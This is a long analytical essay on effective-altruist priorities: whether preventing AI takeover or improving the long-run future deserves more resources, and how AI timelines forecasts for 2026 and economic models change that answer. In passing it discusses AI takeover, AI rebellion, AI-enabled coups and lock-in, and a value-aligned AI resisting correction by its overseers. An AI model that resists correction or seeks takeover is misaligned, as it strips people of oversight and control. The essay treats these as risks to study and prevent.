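MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, in money and labour adjusted for quality. Their main reason is that most people badly want to stay alive, while almost nobody feels a similar urgency about putting distant galaxies to their best use. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each American, and well over $1 trillion to the country. They don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they expect some of this demand for safety to appear as the dangers become more obvious.

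In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Tremlett doubts the trillion-dollar figure. He argues that the official value of a life is meant for much smaller trade-offs and that governments apply it inconsistently. They may spend a fortune to free a few hostages and pass up cheaper ways of saving lives. The criticism is fair, but people could care far more about dying than about distant galaxies without being willing to pay a trillion dollars.

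How neglected work on flourishing looks depends on what it includes. Environmentalists, libertarians and socialists all want a better future, and many people work against autocracy, but very few of them work on preventing military coups that use AI. In May 2026, MacAskill estimated that effective altruists and AI safety researchers still put 10 to 100 times more money and labour into AI safety than into preventing extreme concentration of human power through AI.

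### How much progress the work would make

MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, and call this their least certain estimate. Work on flourishing is neglected because the public has little interest in it, and that also makes it harder. Warning people about a danger they already want to avoid may be much easier than persuading them to care about something new. Some people will actively resist, such as owners of AI systems, who would lose money if those systems gained rights.

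Survival work also includes more projects that one organisation can do alone. A company can fund alignment research, and a foundation can stockpile protective equipment or subsidise ultraviolet lights that kill germs. Rules about AI rights or who owns other star systems require governments, often several of them. Some of these questions will arise only once AI is very advanced, when AI systems may be able to do most of the research and today's work may be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell think the estimated value of early work on such questions should often be heavily discounted, but that the work can still be worthwhile after a 90% discount.

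They have several reasons not to make the tractability estimate even lower. Suppose that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves another 10% of it. If a problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so 10% progress takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. If it is ten times more tractable, a single doubling solves the whole problem. The tractability of most problems where progress is possible should therefore fall within a fairly narrow range.

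The history of AI safety is the reason MacAskill and Trammell find most persuasive. They were once very sceptical that anyone could make progress on takeover risk, and there was almost nowhere to work on it or donate. Years of research and new organisations changed that. Work on flourishing could develop in the same way, starting with small versions of later problems. For example, rules on asteroid mining could set precedents for other star systems, and choices about the values of current AI models could inform choices about superintelligent ones.

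But AI safety is only one success, and people remember it because it grew. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), forum members explained their votes in a debate on the subject. One of them, Zach Stein-Perlman, is optimistic about the very best work on improving the future but expects most of what people would actually do to be confused or doomed. If he is right, a funder who has found an excellent project should probably support it, but shouldn't assume that the next ten will be nearly as good.

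Work on flourishing may also have too little time to mature. AI safety took many years to become a useful field, and superintelligent AI might arrive before a new field could do the same. MacAskill and Trammell think work on flourishing looks better if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task a human can, is at least three years away. Yet they advise many people interested in this work to build up skills or savings first, which adds to the delay. Donors can redirect money faster than people can build careers. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that large donors could pay for AI systems to research these questions as soon as the systems are good enough, before the most important decisions are made.

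### Why the guesses don't give parity

MacAskill and Trammell think the differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, and conclude that flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as survival. But if those two cancel, the difference in scale remains, and they put that at about 100. Taken literally, their guesses favour flourishing by a large margin:

| Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability | Advantage of flourishing |
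|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times greater | 10 times greater | 100 times lower | 10 times |
| 100 times greater | 10 times greater | 10 times lower | 100 times |
| 100 times greater | 100 times greater | 100 times lower | 100 times |
| 100 times greater | 100 times greater | 10 times lower | 1,000 times |

For the two to be equal, flourishing would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable. "Rough parity" is therefore a cautious judgement, not the product of the three estimates. MacAskill gives doubts about tractability as the reason for not being confident that flourishing deserves higher priority. That caution seems sensible, since the scale ratio of 100 comes from imagining perfect futures that nobody knows how to bring about. With a scale ratio of 4.5 instead, flourishing's advantage would range from 0.45 to 45.

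### People disagree about what a good future is

Most people can agree that preventing extinction is good, but they want very different things from the future. In the discussion thread, Ozzie Gooen worries that much of the work to improve the future is zero-sum, because if utilitarians get 5% more of the universe, everyone else gets 5% less. In the symposium, the philosopher and grantmaker Tyler John cynically summarizes attempts to change the long-run future as "longterm power grabs" by people with certain values. John adds that if so, it is better to look for changes that shift power only in the distant future, where fewer people are competing for it.

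Someone could also succeed in shaping the future and regret the result. Tremlett points out that visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad today. A commenter in the thread objects that if people's values are that unreliable, the future may be bad, which would be a reason to doubt survival work too.

Forethought aims for what MacAskill calls "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards the best futures, without first choosing a particular ideal. In viatopia, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions carefully while keeping many options open. Aiming for viatopia answers Gooen's worry for some projects but not others. Preventing a coup benefits nearly everyone except the plotters, whereas a campaign to give one group more galaxies takes them from somebody else.

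### Whether the effects would last

Persistence sceptics think that even successful work on K will "wash out" over time, because laws change, empires fall and children reject their parents' values. Nick Laing, another participant in the thread, asks for an example of work from 20 years ago that aimed to improve the long-run future and still matters. Extinction seems different because it is permanent.

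Forethought replies that history has been unstable for reasons that may soon disappear, so it could still settle into a lasting state. Dictators have always died, and they couldn't choose what the next generation would want. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the government and the army with the copies. Future rulers might also design AI citizens who approve of the regime, and so have no need to suppress dissent. New inventions have often upset the balance of power, but that will stop once people have discovered nearly everything.

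Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that even a power that dominated Earth wouldn't rule forever, because it would face competition from aliens in about a billion years. But a billion years is far longer than any human institution has lasted.

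Lock-in can begin with temporary control. A government might be secure for only ten years, but use that time to secure the next 20, and then another 40. Early decisions could also last through space settlement, since whoever settles star systems first may keep them if they are much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, and thinks most of that reduction will come from things other than human extinction or AI takeover.

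Work on K matters in the long run only if its effects last, are predictably good, and wouldn't have happened anyway. Lock-in helps most with the first condition. Vasco Grilo, commenting on a post about longtermist priorities, imagines that the European Union bans battery cages for hens and never reverses the ban. An extra $10,000 spent on the campaign still has no permanent effect if the ban would have passed a few years later without it. Grilo has a good point, but a delay can have permanent effects if a deadline passes in the meantime. A reform of AI law that comes five years late is useless if somebody locked in the old law the year before.

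Preventing extinction doesn't automatically have lasting effects either, since humans could survive this decade and die out in the next. Ben Millwood, another commenter, points out that people who expect survival to last often rely on space settlement, which would spread humanity too widely for one disaster to reach everybody. But settlement could protect ideas and institutions in the same way.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen asks in the symposium whether the case for improving the future depends on lock-in happening soon. MacAskill largely agrees that it does and thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction is that extinction is at least as likely.

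The wash-out objection also counts against preventing AI takeover, unless people can judge that a civilisation run by AI systems would be worse than one run by humans. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept that judgement but refuse to judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China. Someone could answer that AI systems would differ from humans far more than Americans differ from Chinese people. That is a reason to be more confident in the judgement about takeover, but not to ignore the other comparison.

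### Work that changes both

Many projects would both prevent takeover and improve the future. Slowing AI development, for example, would give researchers more time to make systems safe and governments more time to prepare for coups and decide how to treat digital minds. Forethought lists slowing development among ways to improve the future, but a funder could just as easily list it under preventing takeover.

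Giving AI systems rights could lower or raise takeover risk. Systems that are paid for their work and treated decently have less reason to rebel. But giving them extensive rights too early might cause humans to lose control even without a rebellion.

Alignment research faces a similar tension. One approach, which Forethought calls value-alignment, is to build AI systems that want to do good. Another, corrigibility, is to build systems that let humans correct them. A system with good values might give a president better advice, as an honest adviser would, and do less damage if it took over. But it may also resist correction when it thinks its overseers are wrong. Suppose P is 0.90, K is 0.20 and a takeover is worth nothing. A change in training that raises K to 0.21 is worth making only if it adds less than about 4.3 percentage points to the risk of takeover. If the change also makes takeovers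 less bad, more added risk would be acceptable.

Some people conclude that the division isn't useful. One contributor to the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* argues that few projects fall predictably on one side, and that publicly weighing extinction against other losses could alienate potential allies. Another thinks projects that serve both purposes have more leverage than those that only improve the future. Even so, a funder may have to choose between very different projects, such as a bunker for surviving pandemics and research on AI-assisted coups.

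### Where longtermists disagree

In the debate, held from 17 to 23 March 2025, Forum members voted on whether an extra person or dollar would do more good by making "our extinction" less likely than by improving the futures in which we survive. A footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life that began on Earth, so a takeover in which AI systems killed every human and built their own civilisation didn't count as extinction.

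This makes the votes hard to interpret, because two people could agree that preventing takeover was the top priority and vote on opposite sides. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought AI risk deserved the most attention, but voted against the statement because most work on AI risk improves futures where intelligent life survives. William Kiely ignored the footnote and voted for the statement.

Many who favoured preventing extinction said that improving the future might matter more, but doubted that anyone could do it. Many who favoured improving the future feared that it would contain terrible suffering, especially for animals or digital minds, and saw little point in saving it without improving it first. Others thought extinction, as the footnote defined it, was too unlikely to be the priority.

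Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026) describes a shift in longtermists' focus over the past few years towards risks such as extreme concentration of power. Hutchinson thinks developments in AI partly justify the shift. Current systems can usually work out what people want from a short, vague request, which makes AI with completely alien goals seem less likely. AI is also advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to plan a power grab, but perhaps too fast for governments to prevent one. And the US government seems less respectful of the separation of powers than Hutchinson would have expected.

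The shift could also have worse causes. Fights for control of AI companies have made human ambition more vivid, and concentration of power is easier to discuss with people who don't care about the distant future. But argument did persuade the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who now works at Forethought. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) credits Forethought's essays with dramatically changing the blogger's mind about what to work on.

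MacAskill replies to Hutchinson that AI safety was never mainly about extinction in the sense that matters for the long run, because AI systems would settle space after almost any takeover. MacAskill puts the chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars at under 1%, down from the 1% to 5% given for a very similar question in the 2025 symposium. MacAskill puts the chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation at more than 50%, but gives a lower chance to one whose effects people could predict.

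MacAskill also surveyed 16 people at a summit on existential security in February 2026, though he warns that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. They ranked concentration of human power through AI first and misaligned AI second. Space governance came last of nine, although it could determine who controls nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use. People may accept that a problem is enormous and still prefer to work on a more immediate one.

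Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, rejects the assumption that survival is likely. Colbourn thinks that without a moratorium, there is about a 90% chance that misaligned superintelligent AI will wipe out all life on Earth this century, and that the AI systems left behind won't matter morally. If S and F are both 10%, the two problems are equal in scale, and flourishing's lower tractability is a strong reason to favor working on survival. Colbourn suspects many people who voted for improving the future would change their minds if they thought extinction was this likely.

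Hutchinson's doubts don't depend on such a high risk. Hutchinson still finds it extremely hard to believe that anyone can predictably affect the distant future, but wonders whether that intuition is reliable for a world transformed by AI. Hutchinson leans towards giving risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than before, but worries that this is partly deference to the general mood.

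## How the estimate changes with the date of advanced AI

People often argue that safety work does the most good if advanced AI comes soon. An early arrival leaves the world less time to prepare, so there is more risk of takeover for safety work to reduce. It also leaves less time for others to start working on safety. If AI fully automates AI research next year, few others will have joined the people now working on safety. If that takes twenty years, governments and companies may have hired thousands more, and one additional researcher will matter less.

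Both points are about P, the probability of avoiding takeover. In Forethought's note on timelines, Taylor and MacAskill take them seriously but add that K, the value of a future without takeover, also varies with the date. If someone prevents a takeover in 2027, the governments, companies and ideas of 2027 will shape what follows, and the result may be better or worse than it would be with those of 2035.

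### Three dates

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development:

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets there first | Very likely one of today's leading US companies | Probably a US company or government project, but quite possibly China | The US or China, about equally likely |
| Progress afterwards | Very fast, mostly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
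| The world beforehand | Much like early 2026, with little AI in government and no binding treaties about it | A decade of experience with AI at least as good as that of early 2026 | AI has long been part of ordinary economic life |
| People working on safety | Rich, but unable to spend most of their money in time | More money, staff and knowledge | Twenty more years of research, but perhaps in a crowded field or far from the leading projects |

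Some projects make sense only for some of these dates. Talking to high-school students about AI safety, backing a candidate for state office or building a community of safety researchers in China could take a decade to produce results. A detailed plan for reducing risk with existing techniques is most useful if advanced AI arrives in 2027. Investments in today's leading AI companies are also most useful in that case, because a crash or a new rival could end their lead by 2035.

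### Why the value of the future depends on the date

A later date probably means a slower takeoff, in which AI abilities grow more gradually once AI does the research. AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or helping to produce more of them. Improving software is the fastest of these, and companies will probably automate it first, so an early takeoff would also be fast. Also, if each advance is hard to make, AI will arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards.

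Slower progress gives governments more warning and more time to use controlled AI systems to address the dangers. Taylor and MacAskill expect this to help most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. They think it would help most with pandemics and wars, then coups, then damage to public debate, and least with the corruption of people's values. For example, a government with three years' notice might well stockpile vaccines, but it is less likely to use the time to make sure its citizens will still think clearly about ethics.

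A later date also allows eight to eighteen more years of work in fields such as philosophy, mathematics and the design of institutions. People would have longer to get used to AI at roughly the level of early 2026. The extra time with such AI could improve government decisions, but it could also spread misinformation. Taylor and MacAskill weakly expect the benefits to be larger than the harms.

Taylor and MacAskill see China's growing influence as the main drawback of waiting, because it makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Western companies lead now, and the United States controls the supply of hardware, but China could learn to make its own advanced chips. A late takeoff would also depend more on producing chips in huge numbers, and China may be better at expanding its factories quickly.

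The extra years of exposure to pandemics and war reduce the future's expected value much less. If these dangers destroy an expected 0.2% of that value each year, waiting eight more years loses 1.6% of K and waiting eighteen loses 3.5%. MacAskill's guesses imply losses of about that size.

Overall, Taylor and MacAskill estimate that K is 30% to 50% higher in 2035 than in 2027. With their multiplication corrected, they also estimate that K is 62% to 75% higher in 2035 than in 2045.

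### How much more risk the early work must remove

Since preventing takeover is worth the cut in risk multiplied by K, aiming at 2027 has more leverage than aiming at 2035 only if:

(cut in risk in 2027) / (cut in risk in 2035) > (K in 2035) / (K in 2027)

The right-hand side is about 1.3 using Taylor's guesses and 1.6 using MacAskill's. A team that could cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035 should aim at 2027 only if it could cut the risk in 2027 by more than 1.3 points, using Taylor's guesses, or 1.6 points, using MacAskill's.

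This condition can fail even if the risk is higher in 2027. Suppose the risk of takeover is 30% in the 2027 scenario and 15% in the 2035 one. If the team could remove a twentieth of the risk in either scenario, it would cut 1.5 percentage points in 2027 and 0.75 in 2035. The ratio is 2, so the work would be worth more in 2027. But if the team had time to remove only a fortieth of the risk in 2027, it would cut 0.75 points in both scenarios, and the work would be worth more in 2035 even though the risk is half as large.

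To include the probability of each scenario, which leverage leaves out, multiply the right-hand side by the probability of the 2035 scenario divided by that of the 2027 one. The table shows how many points the team must then be able to cut in 2027 for each point it could cut in 2035:

| Probability of the 2027 scenario | Using Taylor's K | Using MacAskill's K |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the probability of 2035 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
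| The same as 2035 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Twice the probability of 2035 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Three times the probability of 2035 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The probabilities matter more here than the difference in K. Two people who agree about everything in Forethought's note could still plan for different dates if one thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035 and the other thinks the reverse. Each scenario also has to stand for a range of dates, such as 2027 to 2029, and a wider range has a higher probability.

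### Researchers, funders and people improving the future

Forethought advises researchers and policymakers to focus on short timelines if they already know the field and can start immediately. If advanced AI arrives in 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, so each of them could plausibly remove at least 30% to 50% more risk than if it arrives in 2035.

Funders are in the opposite position. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years, since new organisations need staff and the staff need training. With more time, a funder can build up gradually. In a slow takeoff, funders might also have a long period when they can buy the work of controlled AI researchers as good as humans. A funder could then run as many copies of a good researcher as it could afford, without finding or training anyone. Taylor and MacAskill therefore suggest that funders focus on scenarios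 where advanced AI arrives in 2035.

The money and people available for safety work can also grow before advanced AI arrives. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and between 6 and 56 times as large in 2045. The risk they remove would not grow in proportion, because governments and other donors may have solved most of the problem by 2045. Taylor and MacAskill also acknowledge that a movement can die out or change its values.

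People trying to improve the future without takeover are instead advised to plan for advanced AI arriving around 2045. Their work is worth the rise in K multiplied by P, and P is probably higher at later dates. More people will have worked on safety by then, and a slower takeoff makes it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. The main reason to doubt that P is higher later is that today's systems learn from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to give them decent values, while a later kind of AI might learn by playing strategy games.

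This advice seems weaker than the advice to researchers. If P is 0.75 in 2027 and 0.90 in 2045, the same rise in K is worth only 20% more in 2045. That advantage disappears if the rise a team could achieve is one-sixth smaller in 2045. Since P can't exceed 1, someone who puts it at 0.90 in 2027 could gain at most 11% by aiming later. Taylor and MacAskill aren't sure whether people could raise K by more or less at later dates. They expect better ideas and more money, but also less influence. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, and they would lose that access if a government project or a Chinese company took the lead.

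### Doubts about the ranking

Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in their ranking of the dates. They first thought K was probably highest on long timelines, because a world where AI arrives in 2027 looks so chaotic. They changed their minds largely because they had not fully appreciated how much more influence China might have later. They now think a slightly different model could easily put 2027 first.

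One reader objects that the note barely argues for this assumption about China, and asks whether Taylor and MacAskill simply expect American luck to run out. This is a little unfair because they mention chips and factories, though they give hardly any evidence about either. Others have added the argument that US export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips, and that by 2035 these companies will have had about thirteen years to do it.

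The assumption has a smaller direct effect on the numbers than the objection implies. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive advantage in 2027 and a 50% chance in 2045. If the 2045 chance were also 10%, with the difference going to the United States, Taylor's estimate of the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power would rise from about 73% to 90%, and K would rise from about 0.16 to 0.19, still well below the 0.27 for 2035. Most of the gap in K between 2035 and 2045 comes from guesses about whether people in power will have good values and reflect on them well. Chinese influence is one reason for those guesses too, but neither author estimates how much of the gap it explains, so the objection is hard to answer.

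It is also debatable whether takeoff would be slower if advanced AI arrived later. One commenter on an older discussion expects it to be faster, because the world will have more computing hardware by then and a single new idea could put all of it to use at once. Which view is right depends on why AI is late. Progress will probably stay slow if every step is difficult, but it could be extremely fast if only one idea is missing and somebody finds it.

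A different objection is that work aimed at short timelines is more useful if timelines turn out long than work aimed at long timelines is if they turn out short. A commenter in a debate about planning for uncertain dates thinks most people should focus on short timelines, and gives this as one reason. The commenter also finds it easier to design good projects for a world that has changed little, and thinks people reason better about the near future.

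Such spillovers can reverse a decision. Suppose AI will come in either 2027 or 2035, with Taylor's K used for each year. A project aimed at 2027 cuts the risk by 1 percentage point if AI comes then and by 0.6 points if it comes in 2035. A project aimed at 2035 cuts the risk by 1.2 points if AI comes then but by only 0.1 points if it comes in 2027. If each project helped only in its own scenario, the early one would be better only if the probability of 2027 were above 61%. With the spillovers included, that threshold falls to 47%.

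Forethought partly agrees, since research aimed at 2027 builds a community that could move on to other problems if AI comes later. But Taylor and MacAskill reply that putting off all long-term work would do some harm. A research field that needs fifteen years to mature won't be ready by 2045 if nobody starts it until 2032. The same commenter concedes that the case for long timelines would be stronger if a large share of all work should go to improving futures without takeover.

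### Forecasts in late 2026

The 2027 scenario has become much more plausible to many forecasters since Taylor and MacAskill wrote about it in January 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly estimates when AI will take over various kinds of research work. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a leading company would keep if it had to choose between the AI and all its human programmers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August.

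The large change came in November, after the evaluation organisation METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). But the estimate of this speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

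Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even under the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%. They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Most of their methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but several depend on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

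This milestone is close to full automation of AI research, but perhaps slightly easier to reach, because a company could pass it and still find some human researchers useful. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is more sceptical. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the main explanation for faster progress, but Tadepalli points out that it didn't rule out growth in the computing power used for experiments. If that grew at twice its usual rate, it could speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without extra help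 from AI.

Tadepalli also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. However, OpenAI asked about the value of the newest models compared with the older GPT-5.2, so the answer excludes whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

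Superforecasters and AI experts have recently underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to take seriously the forecasts that advanced AI will arrive early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were a little too optimistic.

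A higher probability for 2027 favours work aimed at that date. Someone who gives the 2027 scenario 45% and the 2035 scenario 20% should aim at 2027 even if they could cut takeover risk only about 60% or 70% as much as in 2035. A higher probability for 2027 also undermines the advice to people improving K. If 2027 is five times as likely as 2045, and P is 20% higher in 2045, they should plan for 2045 only if they could raise K more than four times as much in that scenario.

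But there is now less time to reduce the risk in 2027. When Forethought published its note, the end of 2027 was almost two years away, near the short end of the two-to-ten-year range in which it thought work on takeover had the most leverage. By December 2026, the end of 2027 was only about thirteen months away. A researcher who needs a year of training could have helped by starting in January, but probably can't by starting now. The advice to plan for 2027 therefore applies to fewer people, even though advanced AI in 2027 looks more likely.

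Automating AI development in 2027 might also be less dangerous than Taylor and MacAskill assume. Tadepalli notes that METR's evidence covers only AI research, and that a lack of data from other fields could delay the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. If takeoff were slow for this reason, the risk of takeover would be lower than in Taylor and MacAskill's 2027 scenario, and K would probably be higher.

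Lifland and colleagues call for a pause across the industry, followed by an international agreement. Delaying automation from 2027 to 2035 wouldn't necessarily raise K by 30% to 50%, even if Taylor and MacAskill are right about both dates. They expect a slow takeoff in 2035 partly because AI progress would have turned out to be hard. After a pause, though, the methods and chips for a fast takeoff might already exist. On the other hand, governments able to agree on a pause would probably be better than average at preventing coups and wars.

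Mowshowitz warns against any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally against any plan that fails if AI comes later. Few projects can avoid both problems alone, but a group of projects can. A book that takes five years to have influence keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a 20% chance that advanced AI comes first and makes it useless. If that chance is 70%, the book keeps only 30% of its value, but it could still be worth writing if it would do more than three times as much good as anything its author could finish next year.

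## What published estimates assume

Every published estimate of what AI safety work is worth has to include some value for a future without takeover (K), though most never mention K. Economists usually count the remaining lives of people alive today. People choosing careers often add future generations and assume that those generations will live ordinary lives.

### Ordinary lives at ordinary prices

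Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the US government's value of about $10 million for preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

Money can remove only part of the risk, so the right amount to spend is lower. In Jones's model, people spend a share s of their income on safety, up to the point where another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. At that point:

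s / (1 − s) = η × δ × L

Here δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and L is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their yearly consumption. If δ is 1%, η is 0.01 and L is 180, s is about 1.8%.

Jones's full model has a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67% and so raises P, the probability of avoiding catastrophe, by only a third of a percentage point.

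Nobody knows how well the spending would work, so Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mainly where the risk was small or hard to reduce. These percentages come from the ranges Jones chose, not from evidence about safety research. When Jones raised the maximum risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

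Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations. People stand to lose only the thirty years or so that a typical 40-year-old would have left when the danger arrives. A K of 0.068 would hardly affect that loss, because everyone alive today could live comfortably to old age in a future that wasted every galaxy but ours.

The quality of those thirty years does matter. At Jones's baseline, the first dollar spent on safety buys about $4.20 of benefit. If a harsh dictatorship halved the value of people's remaining lives, that benefit would fall to $2.10, and the best share of GDP to spend on safety would fall to 8.3%. If it made those lives worth less than about $2.4 million each, the best share would be zero. Both figures would also be $2.10 and 8.3% if a takeover killed half of all people and left the others to live normally.

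Jones also tries adding one future generation, as large as the present population and with twice as much life to lose per person. This raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%. Anyone who adds many more generations has to consider how good those generations' lives will be.

### Trading risk for growth

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for very fast economic growth. They assume that consumption grows by 1.75% a year without AI in charge and by 5% to 40% a year with it, unless the AI is misaligned and kills everyone at once. They call both AI outcomes takeovers, but in the good one the AI is aligned and serves human interests, so it belongs under K here.

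In their model, extinction is worth zero, and a future without it is worth the satisfaction people get from consumption, discounted over time. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for 5% as much as a year today, and one five centuries from now counts for almost nothing, so a regime that ruined the world in 2600 would barely change the result. At the lowest rate they try, 0.2%, a year five centuries from now still counts for 37%, so the result depends much more on what happens later.

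The extinction risk people should accept in exchange for growth depends heavily on how much they gain from becoming very rich. With 10% growth and a 1% discount rate, they should accept a 40% risk of immediate extinction if satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, which has no upper limit, but only about 0.0006% if satisfaction levels off towards a ceiling.

The second figure is fragile because it depends heavily on the value used for current consumption. In this version, satisfaction is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. The published results imply that C is already about 47,000, so people are at 99.998% of maximum satisfaction and have almost nothing to gain from growth. If C were 50, the acceptable risk would be about 0.5%, nearly a thousand times higher.

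Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, whether or not there is a limit to how satisfying life can be. If there is a limit, ordinary life is already close to it, so people have little to gain by putting it at risk. If there isn't, aligned AI could make life so much better that people have even more to lose by failing to align it.

### People who might live for 1,400 years

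An estimate can count only people alive now and still depend heavily on what happens centuries later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligent AI. If superintelligence arrives safely, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

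In Bostrom's first model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. This doesn't mean anyone should accept a 97% risk. His later models include safety research that makes a launch less dangerous over time, and in these models waiting a few years is usually best when the initial risk is high.

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 14 years of life per person if success brings each person 1,400 years, but less than five months if it brings 40. If a dictatorship made those 1,400 years half as good, the cut would be worth half as much. Much of what lowers K, such as permanent rule by a few people, could therefore matter a great deal to people alive now.

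The decision to launch is less sensitive to the quality of the future. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life today, the highest risk worth taking would rise only from about 97% to 99%. Ignoring quality could therefore be reasonable when deciding whether to launch but a mistake when deciding how much to spend on safety first.

### From one researcher to a change in P

Someone choosing a career needs to know how much one person can change P. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* introduces an interactive tool for estimating the chance that one person joining the field would avert an existential catastrophe. The tool does not assign a value to the future saved.

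*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* continues the calculation to years of life:

| | Low estimate | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion |
| What the whole field achieves | 1% chance of cutting the risk by one point | 50% chance of cutting it by five points |
| Researchers sharing the credit | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years of life saved per researcher | 830 | 5 million |

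The results differ by a factor of 6,000, mostly because the expected cut in risk (second row) is 250 times larger in the middle estimate.

Dividing the field's achievement by its number of researchers gives the average contribution, which is probably more than the next researcher will add. If every doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk, and the field grew from 10 researchers to 2,500, then the average researcher removed 5.5 times as much risk as the next one will.

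A 2022 estimate made the same simplification when comparing the value of a safety career under different views about AI and the future. Its author concluded that the career looks tremendously valuable unless someone is confident of several things at once, such as that the field will have plenty of staff, that its work will almost certainly be useless and that humanity will soon die out anyway. A commenter suggested assuming instead that each doubling of total effort removes 5% to 10% of the risk.

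Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, adopts that suggestion. Hazem is a first-year university student choosing between safety research and starting a company to give away the profits, and wanted an estimate low enough to persuade sceptics. These are the main inputs:

| Input | Hazem's value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Share of the risk removed by each doubling of research | 5% |
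| One new researcher's work | 1.7 researcher-years, out of about 15,000 |
| Share of that work nobody else would have done | 30% |
| People at stake | About 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through a top charity | $4,000 |

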